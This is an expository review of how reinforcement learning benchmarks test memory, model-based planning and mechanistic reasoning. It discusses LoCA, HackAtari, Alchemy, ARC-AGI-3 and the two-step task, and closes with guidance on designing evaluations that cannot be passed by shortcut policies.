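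Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside fixed partners from the start. Each fixed partner repeated one action for a set number of steps before moving on to the next, and began every episode at a random point in this cycle. Suppose a partner repeats each action three times. A feed-forward agent that sees the partner's last action can be right two thirds of the time by always predicting a repeat, but it needs memory to count the repeats and tell when the action will change. Under these conditions, the recurrent agents learned to predict their partners well, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed.

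The same recurrent architecture therefore learned to use memory once the task rewarded it. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks' design is at fault, not the networks' ability. This conclusion follows for the Prediction Game, where they changed the task and the behaviour changed. It is less certain for Hanabi, where none of these studies made a comparable change.

Blind agents also earned non-trivial returns in several MaBrax configurations. This is a stronger result than the one in StarCraft, where the agents could see the timestep. Feed-forward policies did better than recurrent ones overall, probably because a joint's current angle and speed are enough to choose the force to apply.

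### Holding, replacing and combining information

In the T-maze, an agent has to hold one fact until the end of the episode. Many tasks also require it to replace facts that are out of date. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two abilities, which they call retention and rewriting. They describe a memory update as

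m_{t+1} = W(F(m_t), E(η_t))

where m is the memory, η is the latest action and the observation that follows it, F selects what to keep or forget, E encodes the new input and W combines the two. A task that tests only retention puts little demand on F, since the agent can do well by never forgetting.

The Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors, each with a sign that shows which way to turn at its junction, so only the latest sign matters. A correct turn earns 1 point and a wrong turn loses 1. With a single corridor, an agent that always remembers the first sign it saw scores the same as one that always remembers the latest. Over ten corridors, assuming that wrong turns don't end the episode, the agent that remembers the latest sign earns 10 points. The one that remembers the first can expect only 1, because it gets the first turn right and, on average, half of the other nine. The best policy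 still needs only one bit of memory, so the longer task tests whether the agent updates that bit at the right time rather than how much it can store.

Color-Cubes, a second family of tasks, requires the agent to update only some of what it remembers. The agent has to reach a cube of a given colour on a grid, but it sees the colours only at certain moments, and other cubes may jump to new places in the meantime. In the Medium version, the agent sees both colours and positions after a jump. In the Extreme version, it sees only the positions and has to infer which cube moved. For example, suppose the red cube was at A, the blue one at B and the green one at C. If cubes are now at A, C and D, the blue cube must have moved to D, so the agent has to change its remembered position for the blue cube and keep the other two.

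The Trivial version, with one cube and one target, may not need memory, although it is meant to test retention alone. Under the rules, the cubes' positions seem to stay visible after their colours disappear, so a reactive policy could walk to the only cube.

Shchendrigin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent with memory. Agents with classic recurrent networks were the most flexible and robust at rewriting what they remembered. Agents with more elaborate, structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions, and agents with transformers often failed at anything beyond simple retention. The researchers attribute the difference to learnable forgetting, which is built into LSTMs. The memory gap therefore depends on the kind of memory tested. On a rewriting task, an LSTM might do much better than a memoryless agent while a transformer does no better, even though transformers improved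 on the memoryless agent throughout POBAX.

Navigation also requires the agent to combine views from different places. In POBAX's mazes, the layout stays the same in every episode while the starting point and goal change. The network can learn the map during training, so the agent needs memory mainly to work out where it is and which areas it has already searched. If the layout changed too, as in the Memory&Planning Game, the agent would also have to remember the map.

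Shchendrigin and colleagues say the Memory Maze benchmark tests whether agents can combine cues from different times to locate themselves. POPGym Arcade focuses on puzzles and control tasks, while in MIKASA-Robo, simulated robots must recall and update hidden properties of a scene as they handle objects. Synthetic tasks let researchers adjust how much information is hidden and for how long. In some first-person environments, including DeepMind Lab, agents often rely on visual shortcuts instead of long-term memory.

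## Changing the rules to test for mechanistic reasoning

An agent can remember what it has seen without knowing how its environment works, so researchers test for this knowledge by changing one part of the environment and watching what the agent does. Suppose an agent has learned to pull a red lever, which opens the north door of a maze, and to walk through that door to a reward. Researchers then rewire the lever to open the south door instead. An agent that knows what levers and doors do only has to learn that the lever now opens a different door. An agent that has only memorised the route will pull the lever and walk into the closed north door.

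The designer can predict how a memorised strategy will fail after the rules change, so the agent's behaviour is better evidence than its score alone. A low score could have many causes, such as an unfamiliar picture on the screen. But if the agent keeps walking into the north door, it is probably following the old route.

The result also depends on how the agent can find out about the change:

- The designer may announce it, for example with a sign that shows which door the lever opens. The agent then only has to use the information.
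- The agent may have to discover it during an episode, by pulling the lever and seeing the south door open. It needs memory if the evidence doesn't stay in view.
- The agent may be able to learn of it only through retraining. This is true of any reactive policy whose weights are fixed.

Trying the north door once is no sign of ignorance if the agent has had no chance to observe the rewiring.

### A reward that changes in one place

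Neuroscientists distinguish habit from deliberate choice in rodents and humans by changing something in one place and checking whether behaviour changes elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turns this method into a test for reinforcement learning called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T2 always gives a reward of 2, while reaching T1 gives 4 at first and 1 later. The agent can enter a small zone around T1 but cannot leave it.

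The original test has three phases:

1. The agent trains with T1 worth 4, starting from anywhere, until it has learned to head for T1.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it sees the new reward but nothing outside the zone.
3. The agent trains from anywhere again, with T1 still worth 1. At regular intervals, the researchers pause training, start the agent about halfway between the end points and check whether it goes to T2.

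The change is small, but it reverses the best policy almost everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues use a grid 25 cells long and a discount factor of 0.97, which halves a reward's value over about 23 steps. In phase 1, the agent should therefore choose T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, the same calculation favours T2.

A standard model-free method such as Sarsa updates the value of an action only after taking it. In phase 2 it acts only inside the zone, so its values for the rest of the grid still reflect the old reward of 4 and still lead it to T1. An agent with a model has learned in phase 1 which moves lead to T1, so once it learns T1's new reward in phase 2, it can work out that T2 is better without revisiting the rest of the grid.

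Van Seijen and colleagues score agents by their regret in phase 3:

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ

Here f_i is the share of test episodes that reach T2 in time at the i-th check, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that always fails for 10,000 steps and always succeeds afterwards has a regret of 10,000. An agent that switched to T2 during phase 2 has a regret of zero. For comparison, they also trained each method on the changed task from scratch:

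| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Model with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with a tenth of the learning rate | 78,790 | 0 |
| Model that updates only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |

The slowed-down planner took longer than Q-learning to learn the task from scratch, but it adapted perfectly to the change. Learning speed on a single task is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether an agent plans with a model, although researchers often use it for this.

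Some model designs also improve learning on one task but slow adaptation when the task changes. Van Seijen and colleagues compared a model that predicts one step ahead with one that directly predicts the outcome five steps ahead. The five-step model did better when learning from scratch, with a regret of 34,510 against 42,980. On the LoCA test, however, its regret was 34,770, against 1,680 for the one-step model. The five-step model's predictions still reflected the old policy, because the outcome after five steps depends on the actions taken along the way.

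### How MuZero and Dreamer did

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, whose model is less accurate for actions its policy rarely takes. They used a version of Mountain Car with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom, where the car must nearly stop.

MuZero's LoCA regret was 2,240 with its best settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero therefore carried over something useful from phase 2, but it still needed retraining even though the task was simple. A good planner with an accurate model would have needed none. With other settings, MuZero's regret rose as high as 6,120. Doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference.

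In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trace part of the problem to the value network that MuZero's search relies on. Training updates this network only for situations the agent visits, so in phase 2 the network learns nothing new about the rest of the environment.

Wan and colleagues also simplified the test. Almost any algorithm can retrain in phase 3, so they judge an agent by its return in phase 2, measured from starting points all over the environment. An agent passes if its return is close to the best possible and fails otherwise. They draw no conclusion about an agent that never mastered phase 1.

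In a small grid world, three agents with tabular models learned the original task equally well, but only one switched to T2. The other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. They scored lower than Sarsa, which kept taking its original route to T1 for a reward of 1. Someone looking only at the scores might wrongly conclude that Sarsa had adapted better.

They then tested two deep learning agents. PlaNet uses a learned model to search for good actions as it acts, while DreamerV2 uses its model during training to improve a policy. Both agents had to steer a jointed arm to one of two targets, using only images. They learned the original task but failed after the change.

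The failures came from the stored experience that the agents used to train their models. With all the old data still in storage, the model mixed the old and new rewards at T1 and overestimated the new one. When Wan and colleagues cleared the storage at the start of phase 2, the model learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often do this when they train only on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

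*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) solved the problem by changing which data the agent deletes. When a new observation arrives and the buffer already holds enough similar ones, the agent deletes the oldest of those instead of the oldest observation overall. This soon removes outdated rewards near T1 while keeping data from the rest of the environment. With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible return in phase 2.

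Failing the LoCA test is therefore weak evidence that an agent's design rules out planning with a model. PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed with one rule for deleting data from the replay buffer and passed with another. The result can also depend on when the agent is tested. In one small grid world, a simpler agent with a large conventional replay buffer adapted for a while, then got worse as the data from phase 1 ran out, so it would have passed if it had been tested only once, at the right time.

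### What passing the LoCA test requires

The claim by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues that an agent can't pass without an internal world model is right only if "world model" includes a store of past experience. Suppose a model-free agent stores its transitions from phase 1 and keeps replaying them in phase 2. The lower value of T1 can then spread backwards from one stored transition to the next, until the agent prefers T2 everywhere. The agent never predicts anything explicitly, but its stored transitions serve as a model. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that similar behaviour can come from very different internal processes.

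An agent also doesn't need mechanistic reasoning to pass LoCA. The changes in these experiments affect only the reward, so every move has the same effect as before. The perfect scores on the grid came from a planner whose model was only a table of transitions it had already experienced. LoCA tests whether an agent can combine new information with what it already knows, which mechanistic reasoning also requires, but it doesn't test whether the agent can predict something new.

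Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues stress that LoCA is an analytical tool rather than a benchmark, because it isolates one ability in environments where exploration is easy. In the arm task, for example, reaching a target takes only about 25 actions. They expect longer tasks to place heavier demands on planning.

### Breakout with a wall in the middle

An agent that knows how objects affect one another should cope with a new arrangement without retraining. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained agents on the standard game and tested them on altered versions, including one with a wall in the middle, one with the paddle in a different position, and a juggling game.

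A Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, called schemas. Each one lists conditions and a result that follows when all of them hold. For example, one schema might be that a ball moving right with a wall directly beside it will next move left. This rule isn't tied to a particular wall or position, so it also applies to a wall that wasn't there in training. Several schemas can predict the same result, which follows if any one of them applies.

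The network plans by working backwards from a reward to the conditions that would produce it, then to the conditions for those, until it reaches an action it can take now. It derives each plan from the rules, so it has no separate policy to retrain.

Kansky and colleagues report that the network handled the altered games without further training and transferred better than A3C, a leading model-free method at the time. This transfer is closer to mechanistic reasoning than anything in the LoCA experiments, because the network has to predict collisions in places where none occurred during training.

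However, the network relied on a separate vision system to find and track objects, and its designers specified that causes act between neighbouring objects. The learning procedure also assumes that the same conditions always lead to the same result, which rules out many games with randomness. The alterations mostly rearranged familiar parts. If the ball had begun to pass through walls, the old schemas would have been wrong, and the network would have needed new data to replace them.

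### Atari games made easier

An agent may do badly on an altered game simply because the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, where most of their changes make the games simpler. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

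The clearest case is Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In one variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that watches the ball should play equally well. Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trained agents relied on the opponent's position instead, and their performance fell when the opponent behaved differently or disappeared. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had appeared to be following the ball.

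Blüml and colleagues tested a range of agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames in most cases, and they learned nothing further during the test. To measure the effect, the researchers subtracted the score of random play from each agent's score in both versions:

change = [ (M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old) ] / |M_old − R_old|

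M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 in the original game, where random play scores 100, and 400 in an easier version, where random play scores 200. Its advantage over random play falls from 900 to 200, a drop of 78%. The raw score falls by only 60%, which understates the loss because random play scores higher in the easier version.

They also tested about 130 people on 15 games, with one variation of each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a large amount. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the variation has police cars in constant pursuit, and clearly worse on Ms. Pacman, where the variation has a different maze.

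The agents' performance dropped on most of the games. The performance of IMPALA, the best of the agents that learned from the screen, fell by more than 50% on 10 of the 15, and the other screen-based agents did worse. IMPALA's average across the wider set of variations was still above that of expert human players because it had started so far ahead.

Part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar look of the altered games, so Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. The most robust, a set of decision trees called SCoBots, lost less than 30% on nine games. Knowing where the objects are evidently isn't enough to prevent these drops, so the Schema Network's success probably didn't come from its vision system alone.

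The comparison with people favors the people, because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game and could notice after one attempt that the cars had stopped. The agents had fixed weights and saw only the last few frames, so they couldn't use what happened earlier in the test. Comparing the agents with each person's first attempt would better separate what people already knew from what they learned during the test.

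A drop also doesn't always mean that an agent misunderstood the original game. In Kangaroo, the player earns points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting before the rescue. Fighting first may have been a good way to score in the original game. Once the monkeys are removed, the agent needs a new plan, which a fixed reactive policy can't make.

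All the agents in these tests were model-free. The results are good evidence that such agents often learn shortcuts that stop working when the game changes, but they provide little evidence about agents that plan with a model.

### Working out a hidden chemistry

An agent with memory can learn new rules during an episode without any change to its weights. Alchemy, a benchmark that Jane Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this with stones and potions. Potions change the stones' appearance and value, and the agent collects points by turning in valuable stones. The rules for what each potion does, called the chemistry, are hidden and change between episodes. An episode has ten trials of 20 steps, with new stones and potions in each trial but the same chemistry, so what the agent learns in the first trial is useful in the other nine.

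The agent can exploit the structure of the chemistry. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe each stone as sitting on a corner of a cube. A potion moves the stone along an edge to another corner, and potions of the same colour always move stones in the same direction. Colours come in pairs with opposite effects.

Suppose the agent applies a red potion to one stone and sees it move from left to right. A cube has four parallel edges in that direction, so red should have the same effect at the other three left-hand corners. If green is red's opposite, it should move stones from right to left along all four edges. A single test supports predictions about seven cases the agent hasn't tried. Some edges may be missing, so the agent may still have to check its predictions, but reasoning this way is much faster than testing every combination.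 It also fits the definition of mechanistic reasoning, at least for combinations that are new within the episode.

Wang and colleagues provide two useful reference points. One is a simple random heuristic that makes poor use of what it finds out. The other is an ideal observer, which knows how the benchmark generates chemistries and makes the best possible use of every observation. They also trained V-MPO, a strong model-free method, with a transformer for memory. Pinon and colleagues compared these with their own agent, which also has a transformer but uses it to predict what will happen next, and then searches through possible actions with a tree search. They varied the number of times the search could expand its tree before each action:

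| Agent | Score on symbolic Alchemy |
|---|---|
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| V-MPO | 155.4 |
| Tree search, 100 expansions | 79.3 |
| Tree search, 500 expansions | 161.8 |
| Tree search, 1,250 expansions | 207.1 |
| Tree search, 10,000 expansions | 251.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

V-MPO closed only 7% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer after training on a billion episodes. The tree search agent closed 76% with 10,000 expansions, using a model trained on a million episodes of random actions.

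With 100 expansions, the same model scored far below the random heuristic. The agent had no policy or value network to guide its search, so a small search was nearly useless. Its knowledge of the chemistry was the same in every row of the table, and only the amount of planning differed. A low score on Alchemy therefore doesn't show whether an agent failed to work out the rules or failed to use them.

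Pinon and colleagues measured the first of these separately by testing how well the model predicted the effects of potions. Its prediction error from uncertainty about the chemistry was 0.066, compared with 0.11 when they replaced the transformer with a recurrent network. Testing predictions as well as scoring play can locate a failure more precisely.

Alchemy doesn't strictly require decision-time search, since a large enough memory-based policy could make the same choices as the ideal observer. V-MPO's poor result shows that one strong training method didn't find such a policy, and Pinon and colleagues suggest that their planner could help train one.

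The benchmark is also a limited test of new rules because, although the chemistry changes, every chemistry comes from the same family, and the agents practise on that family for at least a million episodes. They can learn in advance that potions come in pairs and move stones along edges, so during an episode they only need to find out which of the possible chemistries applies.

### A new map and a new goal

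In Ritter and colleagues' Memory&Planning Game, the agent receives the new goal but must discover the new arrangement of symbols. An agent called the Episodic Planning Network learned to plan routes in this game. While it processes its stored moves, the network receives the goal but not the agent's current position, so it can't simply trace a path from there.

To find out what a network that navigates city streets computes, Ritter and colleagues froze it after training and trained decoders to read the distance from any location to the goal. After one round of processing, the decoders worked only for locations close to the goal. With each further round, up to six, they worked for locations further away. The network seems to spread information outwards from the goal, much as the classical method for computing V* spreads values from one state to its neighbours.

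The procedure also worked on larger maps. The agent had trained on neighbourhoods with five intersections, and its performance fell only slightly on neighbourhoods with seven or nine. The advantage of four rounds of processing over two was clearer on the larger maps, as one would expect if each round extends the agent's reach. In the last third of each episode, when the agent had done most of its exploring, it achieved 88% of the score of a planner with a perfect map on unseen neighbourhoods of the original size.

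These results are strong evidence of planning with newly acquired knowledge but weaker evidence of mechanistic reasoning, because the map and the goal change while controls such as "move left" always have the same effect. Swapping the controls in some episodes would require the agent to work out what its actions do as well as where things are.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further than these benchmarks because the agent has to find out both what its actions do and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests progress in AI, released it in March 2026 as a set of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The agents tested are mostly large language models, which have broad knowledge from training instead of a policy tuned to one game.

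Scores rose very quickly during 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The scores for March and April come from two editions of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones come from its reports *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The two results for GPT-6 Astra date from the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show progress over time.

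A harness is the software that connects a language model to a game. It passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model receives as input. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation treats its result as the one to compare. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI, the maker of GPT-6 Astra, designed to manage the model's context (the text and images it can take into account at once).

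Context management matters because a language model's weights don't change while it plays. Information it gathers about a game has to stay in its context, or in notes that the harness can return to it. If the model discovers on move 10 that a switch opens a gate, and the record of that move is gone by move 200, it has to rediscover what the switch does. The policy therefore consists of both the model and the harness, and part of its memory is outside the model.

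The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, 37 points higher than with the Standard harness. It worked out the rules well enough to get the higher score, so the lower score can't be due entirely to an inability to work them out. Most likely, the model lost track of useful information under the Standard harness or couldn't use it efficiently.

This difference doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because both harnesses give the model some record of the game, and the Provider Adapter may help in ways other than preserving information, such as organising it. Researchers could isolate memory by varying only how much of the earlier game the model can see.

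The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, while the 99.9% figure shows what this model can do as part of a system built around it. OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated, and the foundation says it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

Neither figure shows how the model solved the games. Working out an unfamiliar game without instructions is much closer to mechanistic reasoning than repeating a trained routine, but a player can also win by trying actions and repeating whatever seems to help. To distinguish mechanistic reasoning from this kind of trial and error, researchers could change a rule, such as which switch opens which gate, after the model has mastered a game and ask it to predict the effects before it moves again.

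## How to design an evaluation that requires the ability it names

A designer can build a whole task so that the simplest policy without the tested ability scores badly, just as a rule change can target one memorised strategy.

### Five steps

1. Name the ability, and say in which sense the task requires it. "Planning" may mean decision-time search, planning during training, or something a network does within its layers. If the designer doesn't choose, a reactive policy trained on a planner's data can count as evidence both for and against the same claim.
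2. Name the cheapest policy that lacks the ability, and train it properly. For planning this may be a fixed list of moves or a reactive network. Without this step, researchers may credit planning with a score that a dozen parameters could earn.
3. Build the task so that this policy fails, then run the policy to check. This guards against mistaking variety for difficulty, since one rule may solve thousands of generated levels, as in CoinRun.
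4. Show that an agent with the ability succeeds. If nothing succeeds, the simple policy's low score may only mean that the task is impossible or that the reward is too hard to find. A hand-written program is enough, provided it gets no information that the agent could never have.
5. Remove the ability from the successful agent and measure the loss. An agent may have a memory or a planner and owe its success to something else, such as a larger network.

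The task and the agent need separate checks because an agent can depend on something the task doesn't require, as Raffin and colleagues' SAC agent did with one of its sensors.

### An invented audit

This example uses an invented benchmark, Courier, with invented scores. The agent has 60 steps to carry a parcel through a warehouse with open and locked doors. It sees the floor plan only on its first step, and after that it sees its own position and the neighbouring cells. Every episode has a new warehouse. The designer says that Courier requires memory to retain the plan and decision-time search to find a route.

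The auditors train each learned policy ten times and test every run on the same 1,000 unseen warehouses:

| Policy | Parcels delivered (%) |
|---|---|
| Open-loop | 12 |
| Reactive | 30 |
| Reactive, with a step counter | 33 |
| Reactive, with the plan always in view | 70 |
| Memory-based | 58 |
| The same memory-based agent, with search | 72 |
| Oracle | 96 |

The oracle is a program that stores the plan and computes the shortest route. It solves 96% of the warehouses, and the other 4% have no route short enough. Because the oracle has the same information as the agents, 96% is a fair upper limit for their scores.

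The reactive policy solves nearly a third of the warehouses by reacting to nearby walls, so those warehouses need neither memory nor the plan. A step counter gives the reactive policy only three more points, so keeping time explains little of the 28-point memory gap. Leaving the plan in view gives it 40 more points, which is good evidence that the agent needs memory mainly to retain the plan.

The claim about search is weaker. With the plan in view, a reactive policy delivers 70% of the parcels, so most warehouses don't require decision-time search. Search adds 14 points to the memory-based agent's score, but a better-trained network might gain those points without search.

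### Too few runs and too little training

Averages can hide what happened in individual runs. Suppose seven of the ten memory-based runs learned to retain the plan and scored 70, while the other three never did and scored 30, like the reactive policy. No run scored near the average of 58. Search raised the seven successful runs to 90 and left the others at 30, because an agent that has forgotten the plan can't use it to compare routes. The average gain of 14 points therefore combines a gain of 20 in seven runs with no gain in the other three.

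If the true success rate is 70%, an auditor who trains the memory-based agent only once has a 30% chance of finding no memory gap. With three runs, the chance that all succeed and show a gap of 40 points is 34%, and the chance that at least two fail, leaving a gap of about 13 points or less, is 22%. So different teams could honestly report either that memory is essential or that it hardly matters.

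Undertraining a policy can make memory seem more or less useful than it is. If the auditors stopped training the reactive policy early, at a score of 15, the memory gap would appear to be 43 points instead of 28. If they stopped training the memory-based policy at 33, memory would seem almost useless.

A benchmark can also appear to require search because the policies were trained too little. If longer training raised the seven successful runs' score without search from 70 to 88 and left their score with search at 90, the benefit of search would fall from 20 points to 2. Auditors should therefore tune every policy with equal effort, train each one until its score levels off, and publish the score of every run.

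### A test of planning that simple strategies can pass

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had to repair a widely used test of this kind. The two-step task, introduced by Daw and colleagues, is meant to show whether a person or animal plans or acts from habit. On each trial the participant chooses A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials the choice leads to the other state. The participant then picks one of two options there, each of which gives a reward with its own probability that drifts between 25% and 75%.

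Suppose the participant chooses A, lands in *b* by the rare route and gets a reward. A habit learner repeats A because A was followed by a reward, while a planner switches to B because B usually leads to *b*. Researchers look for this switch in the data.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free agent and a planner, each at its best settings. The model-free agent won a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that chose at random between A and B and learned only which option to pick afterwards. The original task can reveal how a participant chooses, but it gives the participant no reason to plan.

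Akam and colleagues then simulated a reduced version. The usual route now occurred on 80% of trials, and each state had a single option. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner now received a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the model-free agent.

But the reduced task also made the model-free agent look like a planner. The agent was more likely to repeat a choice after a reward by the usual route than after a reward by the rare one, although its learning rule ignored the route. Good choices produce more rewards by the usual route, and the agent tends to make good choices when it already strongly prefers the better action. It then repeats the choice because of that earlier preference. When Akam and colleagues added a variable to the analysis for whether the previous choice was correct, the false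 sign of planning disappeared.

A better analysis doesn't help against a policy that has learned a shortcut. One such policy, which they call reward-as-cue, is a table with four entries:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

This policy makes no predictions, but it switches exactly where a planner should. Based on the task's probabilities, it should win on about 60% of trials, compared with 68% for a policy that always chose the better action. In the simulations, it earned more than the ordinary model-free agents. Unlike a planner, it bases each choice on the latest trial alone.

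An agent that continually estimated which state was better was much harder to tell from a planner. It chose A when *a* seemed better and B otherwise, without working out where either action led. Its reward was not significantly different from the planner's. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting models to their choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each agent.

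They doubt that this shortcut explains most of the human results, because people usually complete only about 200 trials and hear how the task works beforehand. Animals train for much longer, so they could learn it. The proposed fix is to reverse the routes from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. A reward in *a* then no longer implies that A is the right choice. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an animal version that includes such reversals partly for this reason. An agent could still learn a fixed response to each combination of routes and rewards, so the reversals make the shortcut more complicated but don't rule it out in principle.

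### Five changes that make planning pay

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, confirmed that planning earned almost nothing on the original task, across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness in choice. They found five causes and changed the task to remove each one:

| Why planning earned so little | Change |
|---|---|
| The options' chances of paying were too similar | Widen the range from 25–75% to 0–100% |
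| The chances changed so slowly that habits could keep up | Make them drift faster |
| Rare routes took the planner to the wrong state | Make every choice lead to a known state |
| With two options in each state, both states usually had a good one | Leave one option in each state |
| A win or a loss says little about an option's value | Pay a varying number of points |

Because the routes in the new task are fixed, researchers can't check whether players switch ships after a rare route. The task instead has two starting points, each with its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. A planner that finds treasure on the red planet knows which ship to take from either starting point, while a habit learner has to learn about each pair separately.

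Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of the five changes. Each change alone made little difference, but together they made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times stronger. The factor is large partly because the original relationship was close to zero. The more useful finding for designers is that the relationship was much weaker with only four of the changes than with all five.

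Kool and colleagues then tested the original and new tasks on people recruited online and analysed data from 381 of them. To estimate how much each person planned, they fitted a weight between 0 (pure habit) and 1 (pure planning). The weight's correlation with reward was 0.55 on the new task and a non-significant 0.10 on the original. The median weight rose from 0.27 to 0.48, so people seem to plan more when planning earns more reward. They caution that something else about the new task may have caused the change, such as its predictable routes or the possibility of losing points.

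The new task may also have a shortcut. A habit learner that came to treat the two ships bound for the red planet as the same option would choose like a planner. The designer therefore has to repeat step 2 after every repair, because the simplest policy that solves the new task may differ from the one the repair ruled out.

### What each design choice costs

Randomness, such as sticky actions in Atari games, stops an agent from replaying a fixed list of moves. But it also lowers the best possible score and makes differences between agents harder to detect. On Akam and colleagues' reduced task, an experimenter would need about 1,200 independent trials from each agent for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between scores of 59.4% and 64.9%.

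Designers can vary the levels instead of adding randomness within an episode. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of text games for language models, keeps outcomes deterministic so that researchers can replay games and inspect mistakes. Ten of its games are the same in every episode, and ten change what the player sees but keep the core rule. Unseen levels require more resources to make and to train on, and the designer has to check that the right action changes from level to level.

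Showing information only once can make a task require memory, but it also makes learning harder. A low score may therefore be due to the training method, as it was for Bakker's simpler networks.

### Setting the amount of memory a task needs

Designers often make a memory task harder by hiding more of the observation or by enlarging the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* that neither method isolates memory, because some hidden details matter more than others and a larger task may differ in other ways. For example, a card-matching game with more cards also has more possible moves.

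Some benchmark designers start by specifying which past moments the agent needs to predict the next observation and reward. In one family of tasks, the first k observations are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each later number is the fractional part of the sum of the previous k. If k is 2 and the last two numbers were 0.7 and 0.6, the next is 0.3 and the one after that is 0.9. The agent earns a point for picking the interval the next number will fall in.

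Scores fell as k, the number of recent numbers to add, increased. This held for a range of memory networks trained with PPO and DQN, with ten runs per setting. A simple recurrent network did about as well as an LSTM on these sums, but the LSTM did clearly better when the rule used squares. Wang and colleagues attribute the falling scores to memory demand alone, but a larger k also means more addition. Giving a feed-forward network the last k numbers directly would show how much of the fall comes from the arithmetic.

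Another task family from Wang and colleagues delays each reward by k steps, but the best action still depends only on the current state. They use these tasks to test whether an agent can ignore irrelevant history. Agents with memory did no better on them than a feed-forward network. The tasks would also make a good control in an audit, for checking whether a recurrent network has an advantage even when memory isn't needed.

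This precision makes the tasks artificial. Wang and colleagues also define a measure of how much information each past moment contributes, but it takes too much computation to use in most realistic environments. The effects were also less regular on CartPole, a more familiar task, where longer delays didn't steadily lower scores.

### Planning puzzles with a body attached

Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020) made abstract puzzles more realistic in *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*. In their version of Sokoban, the agent controls a ball that rolls into boxes in a physics simulator. In tic-tac-toe and Go, it moves a robotic arm to touch the board.

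Adding physics to Sokoban let the agent push boxes diagonally or several at a time, and sometimes free a box from a corner by rubbing against its side. Moves that are irreversible in ordinary Sokoban became reversible, which removed much of the need to plan. Mirza and colleagues blocked most of these tricks by putting pegs in the floor at the corners of the grid squares. The agents' solutions then looked more like legal Sokoban, and the task became harder.

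One experiment compared a plain agent with two that received hints. Both hinted agents saw the abstract state of the game and earned extra reward for reaching a suggested next position. One got its suggestions from an expert player, and the other got random legal moves. Comparing the two hinted agents separates the value of knowing a good plan from the value of extra guidance on how the game works.

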